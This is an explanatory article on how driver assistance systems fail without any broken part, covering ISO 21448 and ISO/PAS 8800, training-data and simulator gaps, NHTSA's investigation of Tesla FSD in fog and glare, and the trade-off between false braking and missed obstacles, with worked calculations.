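# Driver assistance failures without a fault: inherent limits, incomplete training and imperfect simulators

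## What it means for a system to fail when nothing is broken

A driver assistance system brakes, steers or keeps distance while the human driver stays responsible. Common examples are automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other traffic. These systems can cause a crash even when every part works and the software runs as written. For example, low sun may wash out the camera image, or a vehicle of unusual shape may look like nothing in the pictures the recognition software learned from. Engineers call such a shortfall a functional insufficiency.

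The main standard on the subject is *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), from the International Organization for Standardization. Safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, and a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence.

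### From the camera to the brakes

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, describes a typical chain from sensor to brake in which the objects to recognise are road signs. A camera sends raw frames to a pre-processing step, which evens out the light, removes sensor noise and can reject a frame that is too dark or has dead pixels. The frames then go to a detector. Developers train the detector on labelled images instead of writing rules for what a stop sign looks like, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. For each new frame, the detector outputs a set of labelled rectangles. A tracking step merges these with data from other sensors and keeps a running list of objects, their positions and their likely paths. The decision step operates the brakes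 or steering based on that list, not the image, so the car will not brake for an object missing from the list, even if the object is clearly visible in the image.

A driver assistance system keeps receiving new frames, so an error in a single frame rarely matters. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of a missed detection, where the system fails to report an object that is there. The system can make up for one missed frame by braking slightly harder a moment later, but if it keeps missing a stopped car ahead, the result is a collision.

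Hawkins requires correct detection of a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A car travelling at 72 km/h covers 20 metres a second and, braking at 6 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. That leaves roughly 47 metres, or a little over two seconds, to detect the sign before braking, which is some 70 frames at 30 frames a second. Misses are not independent of one another, because fog that hides the sign in one frame is still there in the next. If they were independent, a 5% miss rate would produce ten misses in ten given frames only about once in ten trillion tries. An average over many drives can therefore look excellent even if the system misses the sign throughout one foggy approach. For this reason, Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, includes a maximum number of successive errors, alongside the average rate, among the requirements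 that developers may set.

The driver is the fallback. How much falls to the driver depends on the level of automation, for which ISO (2022) uses a scale from the engineering society SAE:

| Level | What the system does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the driving | All of it |
| 1 | Shares the steering and speed control | The rest of the steering and speed control, watching the road, stepping in |
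| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watching the road, stepping in |
| 3 | Watches the road as well | Being ready to take over |
| 4 | Copes with its own failures as well | Nothing, within the set conditions |
| 5 | The same as level 4, in all conditions | Nothing |

Systems at levels 1 to 4 are meant to work only within their operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and traffic that developers designed them for. Driver assistance covers levels 1 and 2 as well as emergency braking, which intervenes only briefly and which ISO lists separately from the levels. At level 2, the system handles all steering and speed control while the driver does all the monitoring. This division is awkward because a system that performs well for months gives the driver reason to watch less.

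### One event, three kinds of cause

A car on a motorway can brake hard with nothing in front of it. Engineers call this false braking, and the cause may be a broken part, a programming mistake or neither.

A random hardware fault occurs when a part breaks. For example, a memory cell fails in the radar unit, and the brake controller receives a distance reading for an object that does not exist. The fault affects one car and not the next one off the production line. Nobody can predict when it will happen, but engineers can estimate how often such faults occur. They guard against them with self-checks and duplicate circuits, and replacing the broken part fixes the problem.

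A programming mistake, by contrast, is a systematic fault. It affects every car with the same software whenever the same conditions recur, until someone corrects the code. For example, many braking functions rely on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their present speed and direction. For two cars in line, it is the distance between them divided by the speed at which they close. If the code has the sign of the closing speed wrong, a car that is pulling away counts as approaching, and the brakes come on. ISO 26262 covers both systematic faults and random hardware faults.

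ISO illustrates a functional insufficiency with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. Every component works, including the radar and camera, and the code does what its programmers intended. But the recognition is not accurate enough to distinguish this sign, seen from this angle, from the back of a car.

A driver cannot tell these events apart, and a safety rating for one kind of cause can give false comfort about another. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They consider a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and what happens if it switches on where it should not. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises and how well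 people can control it. Because the driver remains responsible, they rated this hazard below the standard's lowest safety grade. Yet it could cause severe injuries, and drivers would not always find it simple to control. Under ISO 21448 that is enough to require further analysis, and at this step it doesn't matter how rarely the situation arises. This difference between the standards matters in practice because many insufficiencies appear only in unusual circumstances.

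### From weakness to harm

ISO 21448 describes a chain from insufficiency to harm, and the misread road sign illustrates each link. The insufficiency is a classifier that does not reliably distinguish signs from vehicles. It has no effect on its own, and the car may pass thousands of signs without incident. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that activates the weakness, such as a large sign on a bend that stays straight ahead of the camera for a second or two. The detector then falsely reports a vehicle, and the car brakes at motorway speed, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the surroundings. A lorry close behind may hit the car if its driver reacts too late, while on an empty road the same braking would at most frighten the people in the car.

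The weakness may lie in what the developers specified or in what the equipment can do. ISO calls the first an insufficiency of specification. Its example is a cruise control system whose rule for following distance is incomplete, so the car does not keep a safe gap. The second, a performance insufficiency, is a technical limit such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. Technical limits never disappear entirely, because any system with external sensors has to build its model of the world from limited, incomplete and noisy information, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains.

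ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers. Switching on a motorway function in town is direct misuse, which can itself be the triggering condition, for instance when the car does not react to a stop sign. Falling asleep at level 2 is indirect misuse, which does not cause the system's error but leaves nobody to correct it. In one ISO example, harm occurs only if the car steers a wrong path, the driver is not paying attention, and the driver-monitoring camera misses the inattention because of a triggering condition of its own. The steering function and the camera each have an insufficiency, but nothing in the car has a fault.

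The standard does not cover attacks that exploit security weaknesses, which ISO addresses in a separate document, ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Under ISO 21448, developers also sort driving scenarios according to whether they know of them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas:

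| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. For a known hazard, developers can improve the sensor, restrict the function to conditions it can handle, and test the result. Unknown hazards are harder because nobody can write a test for a scenario that no one has thought of. Developers can find some of them through long test drives and by monitoring cars already on the road. They need a statistical argument that the remaining hazards are rare enough.

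Burton gives that argument a precise form. Let *A* stand for the assumptions under which the function has to work, and *G* for the guarantee that its output has to meet. The function is acceptably safe if

P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the output meets the guarantee. The probability runs over the inputs that cars will really encounter in the operational design domain, and nobody knows that distribution exactly. Testers therefore substitute a measured failure rate, the number of failed test inputs divided by the number of test inputs, which treats every input as equally likely.

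Suppose that low sun makes up 2% of driving but only 0.1% of the test images, and that the detector fails on 20% of low-sun images and 0.1% of all others. The measured failure rate would be about 0.12%, but the rate on the road would be about 0.5%, roughly four times as high. The measured rate is too low because the test images include too little low sun, even though the failures were counted correctly. A larger test set with the same proportions would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate.

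### Sensing, training data and simulators

Some insufficiencies come from sensing and physics. A camera needs light and contrast, and a moving car needs distance to stop, whatever its software does. Better equipment extends these limits but doesn't remove them.

Other failures come from training data. Burton points out that for a learned model the data take the place of a detailed specification. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is a superficial requirement until someone specifies what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, and how much of the pedestrian a parked car may hide. If nobody does, the examples in the data determine the answers by default. Hawkins's sign detector had ordinary gaps of this kind. It was meant for British roads, but its roughly 52,000 images came from German ones. The developers could find and remove the signs that do not occur in Britain,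 but they also found too few images with heavy rain, which they could not fix by removing images.

Their remedy was synthetic images, made with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Simulation can contribute to a failure in two ways. A simulator that supplies training data can introduce a weakness into the detector. If the artificial rain lacks some feature of real rain, for example, the detector adapts to the wrong thing. A simulator used for testing can also hide an existing weakness. If simulated pedestrians stand out from their background more clearly than real ones do, a poor detector passes the test and is used on the road.

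The two can also combine. In Hawkins's example, the final check also uses synthetic images, with haze standing in for fog, and the chosen model keeps its required accuracy up to a haze setting of 0.5. People from outside the development team assembled these images, which is a sensible precaution against shared habits of thought but does not protect against a defect in the artificial fog that the training and test images share. If both sets leave out the way headlights glow in real fog, a good score does not show how well the model handles headlights in fog.

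Developers still have strong reasons to use simulators. ISO notes that only simulation provides a complete and true description of the scene against which to check the system's output. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a commentary by an association for automotive test standards, adds that road tests are hard to repeat exactly and can never cover every possible scenario. ASAM considered it crucial to combine virtual tests with test tracks and real driving, but found no details on how to do so in the draft of the standard it reviewed. The later ISO/PAS 8800 has a subsection on virtual and physical testing.

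### Is a gap in the training data a design mistake?

A gap in training data could be classed as a systematic fault. Somebody chose the data, and if they chose badly, every car with that detector fails whenever the missing condition comes up, and a better data set fixes the problem. A separate category then looks unnecessary, or worse, like a way for a manufacturer to report that nothing was wrong. This objection has some support in specialist usage, since Czarnecki and Kuwajima themselves write of "safety faults" that stem from insufficiencies.

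ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but says they call for different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. For a learned detector, that assumption is in doubt. A deviation can also be defined only against a specification, and Burton observes that listing the correct output for every possible input is not feasible except in trivial applications. An engineer could review the training software line by line, find no error, and be no closer to discovering that the data contain too few examples of rain.

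ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) builds on the same division. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its insufficiencies, and it adds a procedure for analysing data sets. According to Hawkins's summary of the requirements, developers have to look for insufficiencies in the data, trace their root causes and specify countermeasures, while "classic" systematic faults stay with ISO 26262. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the change as a shift of attention from the implementation to data and tooling. It also finds a weakness in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been translated into error rates for the AI component. For level 3 systems, this has not been done.

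The reply is convincing as a guide to engineering work, but it leaves the boundary between categories unclear. Hawkins's example includes a written requirement that the data represent each viable combination of listed conditions, including heavy rain. If a team ignored such a requirement, it would have departed from its specification, and the result could fairly be called a "systematic fault". If nobody had thought of rain, the specification would be insufficient. If the data included plenty of rain and the detector still failed in it, that would be a performance insufficiency. The three cars would behave alike on a wet road, and engineers could distinguish them only by their development records. The classification doesn't determine blame, because a training gap can be an insufficiency under ISO 21448 and also the result of careless work.

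The wording may change, because ISO is revising both documents. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from June 2022, and ISO began the working-draft stage of a successor on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to issue guidance before a full standard exists. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned a plan to replace it with a two-part specification. Instead, on 7 October 2026, it registered a project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which begins a new series. The 2024 document's scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately, while the new series' scope lists only "AI errors".

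## Tesla's camera-only system in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's most ambitious driver assistance system. It steers, brakes and follows a route in towns and on motorways, but it is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD switched on struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. A Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three crashes involved Model 3s, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla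 FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary stage and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is required before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and nine crashes involving one death and one injury. Investigators also planned to analyse six more recent incidents. Their published findings describe software that did not detect when the cameras' view was too poor, and mention no broken part.

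### A working camera that sees too little

A car shows up in a camera image only if it is brighter or darker than its background. Engineers express this contrast as the difference in brightness divided by the brightness of the background. Fog droplets scatter some of the car's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it, so the car fades into the grey. The contrast falls exponentially with distance:

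*C*(*d*) = *C*₀ e^(−3*d*/*V*),

where *C*₀ is the contrast close up, *d* is the distance and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 150 metres and a car differs from its background by 30% close up, the difference is about 11% at 50 metres and 4% at 100 metres. Dust has a similar effect, and a gust of wind can raise it within seconds.

Glare reduces contrast because sunlight scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which adds a veil of light across the picture. A veil nine times as bright as the background cuts contrast to a tenth of its original value. If the light is stronger still, the pixels reach their highest possible reading, and a white lorry and the sky behind it produce the same number. Later processing cannot recover the difference. A shorter exposure can keep the sky within range, but the shaded back of a car may then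 come out almost black.

Radar uses radio waves instead of visible light. The delay before an echo returns gives the distance to an object, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. Car radar commonly uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog weakens them very little. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, an article on a Romanian technology site, mentions stray reflections and misread objects among radar's errors, and notes that cameras detect colours, lane markings and traffic lights.

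Fog is a harder problem for the car than a broken camera. A broken camera sends no frames, or frames with dead areas, which a simple self-check can catch. In fog, the camera delivers frames on time and every pixel works, but the picture is so pale that an empty road looks much like a road with a grey car on it. A mechanic who tests the camera after the fog lifts will find no fault.

### The software that should have noticed

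Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. To offset some of the risk, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. UN rules require comparable systems to detect their own limits.

NHTSA found that this second layer had also failed. In the crashes its investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the software either missed the poor visibility or warned too late for the driver to react. According to NHTSA, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in each of these additional crashes. The agency does not say how many there were, or whether any are among the nine.

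Two layers of protection work well if they fail for different reasons, but Tesla's braking and its check on image quality depend on the same cameras. Glare that hides a car can also cause that check to fail, and the driver then gets neither braking nor a warning.

Some of the weakness may come from training data. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how large the training and test sets were for two versions of its visibility software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. The request implies that Tesla trained this software on examples. If so, the software can have gaps, as an object detector can.

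The alert threshold also matters. Suppose visibility is dangerous in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and the software raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. Drivers would get about ten false alarms for every real one and would soon ignore the alerts. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but real warnings would come later or less often. NHTSA asks about a similar trade-off in braking, namely whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility also made FSD miss more real hazards.

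Tesla also made the alert less noticeable. In 2024 it changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to see any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A driver who is looking at the road, as the manual requires, can easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report of that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, without necessarily preventing them, if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA is concerned about the software "both as originally deployed and later updated", although in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had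 received it.

The count of nine may be too low. In a companion document with the same title, which closed the preliminary stage, NHTSA says that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then in the public file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that one of Tesla's answers has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it.

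### How far a car travels after a late warning

NHTSA does not specify how long "immediately before" is, but each second matters. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. American road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and start braking, during which the car would travel 75 metres. An alert driver might need 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² then takes another 75 metres in either case.

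If the warning comes *t* seconds before the impact would occur at constant speed, and the driver needs *r* seconds to react, the speed at impact is

√(*v*² − 2*av*(*t* − *r*)),

where *v* is the initial speed and *a* the braking rate. The formula applies once *t* exceeds *r*; with less warning than that, the car hits at full speed.

| Warning before impact | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 2.5 s reaction |
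|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 108 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 97 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 68 km/h | 97 km/h |
| 4 seconds | Stops just in time | 68 km/h |
| 5 seconds | Stops just in time or earlier | Stops just in time |

Both reaction times are assumptions, and a driver who relies on FSD may well take longer. A warning one second before impact comes too late to help at either reaction time.

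In thick fog, even perfect software would warn of an obstacle too late. When visibility is 100 metres, a stationary car 150 metres ahead is invisible. The driver needs a warning about the fog itself, or the car has to slow down on its own. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react can stop within 100 metres only from about 82 km/h or less.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD handing over control. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 60 metres if the system takes two seconds to recognise the problem. NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would show at what speeds FSD can stop for an object it detects.

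Tesla has also been asked which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It can list only those it has discovered, so even an honest answer will leave out what ISO calls unknown hazardous scenarios.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has publicly defended removing radar. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more confusion than information. He also argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

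The first argument rests on a real difficulty. A radar with poor angular resolution can confuse a metal sign above the road with a stopped lorry on it. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose between them. The car can brake whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, which exposes it to the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the car then misses every obstacle that either sensor misses. For instance, if the camera misses 40% of stopped cars in fog and the radar misses 10%, independently of each other, the car misses 4% under the first rule and 46% under the second.

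But Musk's argument concerns average performance, and most driving takes place in clear air. Radar could make a system slightly worse in those conditions and still make it much better in fog. Disagreement between the sensors is also useful. If the radar detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the camera shows nothing, the camera's view may be degraded, which is what Tesla's degradation software failed to recognise. With cameras alone, the software has no independent measurement to check the image against.

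People drive by sight, but they also crash in fog and low sun, so the comparison with human eyes does little to settle whether cameras alone are enough. A careful driver will squint, lower the visor and slow down without waiting for a warning. To match that driver, FSD would have to judge accurately how well it can see.

Before Tesla dropped radar, its engineers reportedly warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. In private messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of the news site Electrek, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but maintained that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that such radars were already available, and Musk did not answer that point. Lambert published the messages, and Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) recounts the exchange. The disagreement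 is therefore partly about which radar to consider, and an argument against the coarse units of 2021 is little evidence against the imaging radars on sale now.

Tesla has also sought to make better use of its cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for human viewing. That could help considerably, because a processed picture often has 256 levels of brightness and a raw reading often has thousands, so the raw data may preserve a faint outline that ordinary processing would round away.

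Raw readings still have limits. Once pixels reach their maximum, they give the same reading for the lorry and the sky, and software cannot recover the difference. In fog, random variation in the light also limits detection. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%. A distant car with less contrast than that cannot be distinguished from noise in a single pixel, although averaging over many pixels recovers some of the contrast. Tesla's claim was about glare, so it would not settle the fog and dust cases even if it were entirely correct. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the feature.

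During the preliminary stage, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal paper titled "Radar Saves Us", which could be the best evidence of the company's reasoning but is not public. NHTSA demanded the communications, test records and data behind it in the July letter. Lambert thinks the paper "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss. Playtech is more cautious, noting that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow scenario. NHTSA has the paper and describes it as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a vision-only system. That description is good reason to think the paper addresses those limitations, but it doesn't show what Tesla concluded about them.

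### Can a design limit be a defect in US law?

A driver assistance system can be legally defective in the United States even if no part is broken and it was built as designed. The federal vehicle safety statute defines a defect to include defects in performance, construction, components and materials. It defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents that arise from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a component is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures that result from foreseeable abuse by owners.

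In December 2023, during an earlier NHTSA engineering analysis of Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because the controls meant to keep drivers attentive might not prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but issued a software update as the remedy.

In 2026 NHTSA denied a petition which argued that the pedal controls in Teslas lead drivers to press the wrong pedal. The agency denied it because a review of the data found no sign of a safety defect, not simply because the controls worked as designed.

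The FSD case involves nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, or one for every 356,000. That ratio is a weak measure of the risk, because most of those cars may rarely have used FSD in fog or glare, and Tesla may not have identified every crash. Tesla could still cite it to argue that the failures are too few. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD on, but a useful rate would also need the mileage driven in poor visibility.

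Tesla could also point to the driver, who can see the fog and whom the manual instructs to stay attentive with hands on the wheel. This argument is serious for a level 2 system, but a driver can see fog without knowing whether the cameras can cope with it, especially if FSD has driven well through rain and darkness for months. Tesla would also find it harder to call drivers' reliance on FSD unforeseeable if the company had encouraged it. The July letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video said that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had raised a related concern about a different feature, warning Tesla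 in a letter that it could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD (Topka, 2025).

In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026 it has alleged more narrowly that the degradation detection fails to recognise poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. It has not alleged that the absence of radar is a defect. Tesla could in principle remedy the alleged defect in software, with earlier warnings, lower speeds or a refusal to operate in fog. In its letter, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla intends to file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, on what technical or legal basis it declines. A recall would require Tesla to notify owners and put the remedy on record with the regulator.

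### Version 15 and the open investigation

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users on 21 November 2026. The release notes in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026) include better handling of speed in bad weather, which could address part of the stopping-distance problem. They list no change to the warnings about poor visibility. They also include less strict attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles, which is a change for the worse for a driver who may have two seconds to take over.

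Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives neither the starting figure nor the conditions in which it measured the improvement. Even if the figure is correct, it is an average, so it would not show how FSD performs in fog.

Another new feature, Reality View, generates a moving picture of the surroundings on the car's screen. Owners report that it shows a clear road in thick fog, according to *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* (极果, 2026), a self-published Chinese article. This is weak evidence, and the system may really be extracting faint outlines from the camera images. A generated road without fog could still mislead a driver about how much the cameras can see, and the article advises against watching the screen instead of the road.

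The investigation remained open in early December 2026, with no recall and no public answer from Tesla to the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the latest official document in the case, moved the deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. On 4 December, NHTSA rejected a separate petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden unintended acceleration, as Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reports.

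## Braking for nothing and not braking for stopped cars

The fog and glare investigation concerns hazards that Tesla's system failed to detect. Tesla has also faced an inquiry into the opposite error, braking on clear roads. Developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, because both depend on how much evidence the software requires before it brakes. Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary objects at motorway speed so that it would not brake for bridges and signs. In 2024, two Fords drove into stopped cars without braking, and three people died.

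### Teslas that slowed on clear roads

NHTSA opened its inquiry into unexpected braking on 16 February 2022, after a rise in complaints from owners of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day it opened the inquiry, which covered 695,000 vehicles. The agency announced on 2 July 2026 that it had closed the inquiry, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

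NHTSA's closing document of 29 June, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or 25,900 in total without duplicates. Typically, a car travelling at motorway speed with nothing ahead in its lane slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane. NHTSA found no crashes.

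A rough calculation shows why such braking seldom causes a collision. Suppose a car loses 24 km/h in two seconds, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres. At 108 km/h, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 60 metres. A lorry driver following at 10 metres, or someone who looks away for several seconds, has much less margin.

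Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the unneeded braking. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with three more in 2026 before the case closed. The updates probably helped, but complaints are an imperfect measure. NHTSA notes that the complaints coincided with publicity, including recall 21V846 and the opening of the inquiry, so some of the decline may reflect fading attention. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

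A systematic fault could have caused the same complaints, although the shadows fit a functional insufficiency better. Some of Tesla's data also matched the timing of its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But NHTSA does not give a cause, and it describes the updates too briefly to show whether Tesla corrected a mistake or adjusted how readily the car braked.

### Choosing a threshold

A detector gives each possible object a score, and the software treats the object as real only if the score exceeds a threshold. Some shadows score higher than some real cars, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose the highest score in a frame of empty road follows a bell curve centered on 0, and the score of a stopped car follows one centered on 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. At 10 frames a second, the system processes 36,000 frames an hour.

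| Threshold | False detections | False alarms per hour | Frames in which it misses a stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 frames | 49 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 frames | 1.1 | 16% |
| 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 frames | 0.36 | 23% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million frames | 0.01 | 50% |

At 10 frames a second, a false detection rate of one in 100,000 frames produces 0.36 false alarms an hour, or one every two hours and 47 minutes. Together, 695,000 cars using the function for an hour a day would have about 250,000 false alarms a day.

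At night, an unlit car might score around 4 instead of 5. With the threshold still at 4.26, the system would miss it in 60% of frames. Lowering the threshold to 3.26 would bring that back to 23%, but would cause about 20 false alarms an hour.

A better sensor or better training data can reduce both errors by moving the two sets of scores further apart. But with a given detector, developers have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Some put the limit in writing, as the developers of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking system, did for false braking.

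### Waiting for several frames

Another remedy is to brake only after several detections in a row. But errors in successive frames are not independent, because a shadow that causes a false detection usually lasts for more than one frame. If they were independent, requiring three detections would reduce the false alarm rate from one every few hours to about one every three million years.

Let *p* be the share of frames with a false detection, *c* the chance that a false detection continues into the next frame, and *n* the number of detections required. The number of false alarms per hour is then

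36,000 × *p*(1 − *c*)*c*^(*n*−1).

With *p* at one in 100,000 and *c* at 0.9, false detections come in runs of ten frames on average. If a single frame is enough to trigger the brakes, the system produces one false alarm every 28 hours. Requiring three consecutive frames lengthens the interval to only 34 hours, because most runs last at least that long. Reducing false alarms tenfold would require 23 consecutive frames. These span 2.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 66 metres, and it then needs another 75 metres to stop.

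The same rule delays braking for real obstacles. A detector that misses a stopped car in 23% of frames will detect it in all of three given frames only 46% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

### Stopped cars, bridges and signs

Ford's system combines a camera with radar, which Tesla gave up. Radar measures closing speed directly, which makes moving traffic easy to distinguish from stationary objects. If a Ford travels at 120 km/h behind a car doing 100, it closes on that car at 20 km/h and on barriers and bridges at 120. It also closes on a stopped car at 120 km/h, so closing speed doesn't distinguish that car from the roadside.

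The radar then has to rely on direction, which it measures much less precisely. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For 4-millimetre waves and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or a little over 2 degrees. At 150 metres, this angle spans 6 metres, while an American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide. An echo from a sign on the verge can therefore seem to come from the lane ahead.

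Height is no easier to judge. From 150 metres, a sign 5 metres above the radar is less than 2 degrees above a car at radar height. At 50 metres the angle is almost 6 degrees, and the radar has a better chance of telling them apart. But a car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so at 50 metres it can no longer stop in time.

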